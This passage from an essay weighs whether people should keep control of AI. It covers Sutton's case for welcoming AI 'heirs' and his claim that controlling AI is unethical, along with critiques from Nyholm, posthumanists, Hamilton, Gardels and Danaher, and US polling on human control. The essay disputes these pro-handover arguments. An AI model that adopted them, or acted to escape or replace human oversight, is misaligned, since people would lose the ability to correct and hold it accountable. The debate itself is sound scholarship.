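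Sutton also gives reasons to welcome the change, since something inevitable can still be bad. He sees it as a great transition in the universe, from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to designed beings. In *The future of AI*, a summary of a talk, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that the present situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect, and that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons anyway. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

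Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Similarly, a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton answered that change should be voluntary.

Sutton's condition is a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that the change is inevitable. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and a change they can refuse isn't inevitable. Anyone who accepts the condition has a reason to preserve people's ability to refuse, which is an important part of control.

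The heirs might feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a civilisation full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Sutton admires intelligence and design, but neither guarantees that anyone will be there to enjoy the results. There is no reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so people could create such a civilisation by mistake.

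Bostrom's picture gives a strong reason not to replace people but a weaker one to keep them in control, because people who lived comfortably under machine rule would still enjoy their lives.

### Is it wrong to want control?

Sutton also has a moral objection to keeping AI under control. He argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

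The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes a related worry seriously, but he does not recommend handing over control. He points out that the value of control depends on who is controlling what. People admire self-control, often for its own sake, but they condemn one adult for controlling another. When an AI system extends its user's own agency, controlling it resembles self-control, and losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. Nyholm is more troubled by the wish for complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but he thinks dominating a lifelike robot could symbolise something wrong even if the robot felt nothing.

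The symbolism is debatable, since people often control others without wronging them, as parents do. Nyholm's practical advice is more convincing. He suggests building AI that extends people's agency and avoiding humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason to make one. This advice also answers much of Sutton's objection, because people who worry about enslaving artificial minds can choose not to create them.

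If somebody created such minds anyway, those minds might deserve freedom, but that wouldn't mean they should rule. A country that abolishes slavery owes the people it frees equal rights, not power over others. Equal rights could still put AI systems in control if each system had a vote and could copy itself a million times.

### Posthumanism and human mastery

Posthumanists reject the idea that humans stand apart from and above the rest of the world. *What Remains of the Human in the Anthropocene?* (Henry, 2020) cites the philosopher Francesca Ferrando, who sees the ecological crisis as a symptom of a deeper problem and wants people to give up their privileges over other species. Henry imagines a society in which humans, animals, hybrids and artificial beings have equal ethical and political standing. Anyone who wanted to exclude one of these groups would have to justify it.

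That doesn't mean letting companies' AI systems run the planet. In *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, Schütze and Latzer (2026) describe an "ecocentric critique" of human superiority, which favours care and repair over control and exploitation. They argue that plans to upgrade humanity with AI and biotechnology reinforce human-centred thinking, because people would be re-engineering themselves as they have already re-engineered the Earth. From this point of view, creating Sutton's heirs looks like another attempt at mastery.

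If human mastery caused the ecological crisis, people have a reason to stop the activities that caused it. Handing those activities to machines wouldn't necessarily stop them, since an automated coal mine still produces coal. Schütze and Latzer also discuss writers who object to blaming all of humanity because, they argue, a small, wealthy minority did most of the damage. If those writers are right, the remedy may be to give more people a say over industry.

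Even Henry proposes a safeguard for machines, a rule from Isaac Asimov's science fiction that forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, to let humanity come to harm. Somebody would have to build this rule into the machines and check that it worked.

Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer on climate and ethics, thinks posthumanism makes the crisis harder to solve. In *Thinking the Anthropocene #1 Towards a new anthropocentrism*, Hamilton (2026) argues that humans are the only animals that can change the Earth's history and also decide to stop. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, changed it too, but they "made no decisions". Hamilton doesn't think this power gives people a right to exploit the Earth, but he argues that writers who spread agency across animals, landscapes and networks leave nobody to take responsibility for repairing it. He counts actor-network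 theorists among these writers, and Bisconti and colleagues also found their approach too flat.

Hamilton doesn't discuss AI in this essay, but his argument applies to it. If AI agents ran the world's mines and power stations and people could no longer redirect them, people would have changed the planet and then lost the ability to stop. An AI might be able to decide to stop, which would weaken the claim that only humans can. But voters can't remove an AI from office, and a court can't make it pay for damage with its own money, so it is unclear how anyone could hold it accountable for its decision.

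Hamilton admits that he has no easy answer to which humans are responsible. In a second essay, *Thinking the Anthropocene #2 Tragedy and politics*, Hamilton (2026) notes that China now emits more greenhouse gas each year than the United States, Japan and the European Union combined. The countries that did the most to cause climate change can therefore no longer do the most to limit it. AI may raise the same difficulty, because the company that built a harmful system may not be the one that can still stop it.

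### Mastery of nature and self-government

If people gave up trying to master nature, they might seem to be giving up self-government too, and Hamilton's second essay offers some support for this. He argues that the modern idea of a free person grew out of the mastery of nature, and that liberal freedom could have emerged only in the unusually mild and stable climate of the last 10,000 years. He thinks that kind of freedom is now at risk because people have destabilised the climate.

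But mastery of nature and self-government can exist separately. A town that votes to remove a dam and let its river flood the meadows is governing itself by choosing to give up some mastery of the river. A dictatorship can build dams while its people have no say in how they are governed. The engineers who staged floods on the Colorado River had stopped trying to command it, but they still chose what the floods should achieve.

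If Hamilton's history is right, self-government will be harder in a less stable climate. He thinks elections reward optimism and growth, which makes democracies bad at dealing with irreversible losses. But he also expects decisions about whom to protect from disasters such as floods to become the central issue in politics. People who might be left unprotected have good reason to want a say in those decisions.

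A handover to machines could have the opposite result, with nature under control and people no longer governing themselves. Gardels recalls in *Post-Anthropocene Humanism* that Lovelock imagined something close to this late in life. Lovelock speculated that civilisation might come to resemble a hornets' nest, in which algorithms gave everyone a function to use resources efficiently. He thought that people who lived in nests might be happy. They might be, but they would have no say in their function.

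Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, looks for a position between mastering nature and submitting to machines. He follows the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who argues that technology is part of what makes people human, but they also remain animals with bodies. People therefore can't reject technology altogether or escape their dependence on the Earth. Gardels proposes a principle of restraint, which he calls by the Greek word *katechon*, that would keep people from being bound by either their tools or natural necessity.

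Restraint is a sensible aim, but Gardels doesn't say who should hold back which technology. A city that followed his advice might let AI plan its bus timetables but not decide who gets public housing. It would need officials or voters who could enforce that limit, so even this middle position depends on people keeping some control.

### Good decisions that nobody understands

Suppose the city lets software allocate the housing after all, and the software does it better than officials did. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, a paper from 2016, argues that something would still be wrong. John Danaher, a philosopher of law, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions. This can happen without any machine seizing power. His argument is short:

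1. A public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in making it and can understand how it is made.
2. Relying more on algorithms makes both of these harder.
3. So relying more on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He models it on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Even if some group did know best, everyone else could reasonably object to its rule if they had no access to its reasons.

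Danaher illustrates the problem with an example from Amazon. In some of the company's warehouses, software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. This saves space, and everyone can understand why the company does it, but no worker could find anything without the software. Danaher fears the same could happen with public decisions, as simple systems gradually become too complex for anyone to follow.

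He thinks that to treat a family as equals, the city would have to let them examine and challenge the factors that counted against them. Telling them that the housing software puts the neediest people first wouldn't be enough. This is hard because companies keep their software secret, people often can't tell why a system that learns from data produced a result, and each program interacts with many others.

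Danaher accepts that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and that they might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. He looks for ways to keep these benefits, but doubts that any single approach would be enough. Human reviewers would need specialists to explain the software, which would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts. A personal AI assistant could explain it instead, but somebody else would have designed the assistant, and its user might just do what it recommended. He notes that in chess, teams of people and computers did best when the people deferred more to the computer.

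Danaher's first premise may set too high a standard for public decisions. Few people understand how a central bank sets interest rates, yet most accept the result, partly because they can vote out the politicians who gave the bank its job. Danaher replies that this kind of deference is a compromise that people should overcome if they can. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to other wrongs, such as violating the public's rights, and that algorithms don't seem to have the same obligations as human rulers.

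The point about other wrongs seems right, since few people would call a government illegitimate because its weather forecasts are hard to follow. The point about obligations matters less in practice, because even if the software has no obligations to the family, the city that uses it still owes them a reason. So at a minimum, somebody at the city has to understand the decision, explain it and be able to change it. Unlike the fear of bad outcomes, this is a reason to keep people in control even where machines would decide well.

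### What Americans say they want

In a poll published by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 8 October 2026, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

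People can say in a poll that human control is important without giving anything up for it. A harder question would be whether they would rather wait three weeks for a person to decide on their loan or get an immediate answer from software. "Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. If five executives directed every AI system, humans would be in control, but most people who agreed with the poll statement would probably object.

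In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives similar figures for US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February, with 63 per cent saying too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Only 19 per cent said the pace was about right, but 16 per cent said they weren't sure, and some of them might have chosen "about right" if they had had to give an opinion.

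The worry crosses party lines. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. But people can dislike the pace for reasons that have little to do with control, such as concern about their jobs or a nearby data centre. These surveys also covered only Americans, and people in other countries may feel differently.

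### What experts expected

The best-known survey of what experts expect, Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), is now fairly old. It reports answers from 540 people, including developers, business leaders, academics and activists. Pew and Elon University asked them whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would be designed to let people "easily be in control" of most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

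The wording combines several questions. A person could answer no because they expected machines to escape human control, or because they expected companies to make the settings hard to find. The answer also depends on what counts as "easily" and "most".

Pew Research Center calls the canvass nonscientific, and the 540 respondents weren't a random sample of experts. Pew says the questions first went to a mainly American list of experts that the two organisations had built through earlier studies. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. If the sample had been random, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points, and a majority of all experts would probably have said no. Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023) dates the canvass to between late June and early August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so the respondents made predictions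 about AI agents that hardly any of them could have used.

A newer survey would still be weak evidence of what will happen. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Experts probably follow the field more closely, but no one has a track record of predicting whether people will keep control of AI, because nothing quite like it has happened before.

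Expectations can also change the outcome. The worst predictions about CFCs didn't come true, largely because governments acted on them. A forecast that people will lose control of AI could prove wrong for the same reason. But if enough people decide the loss is inevitable, they may stop supporting the laws and training that could prevent it.
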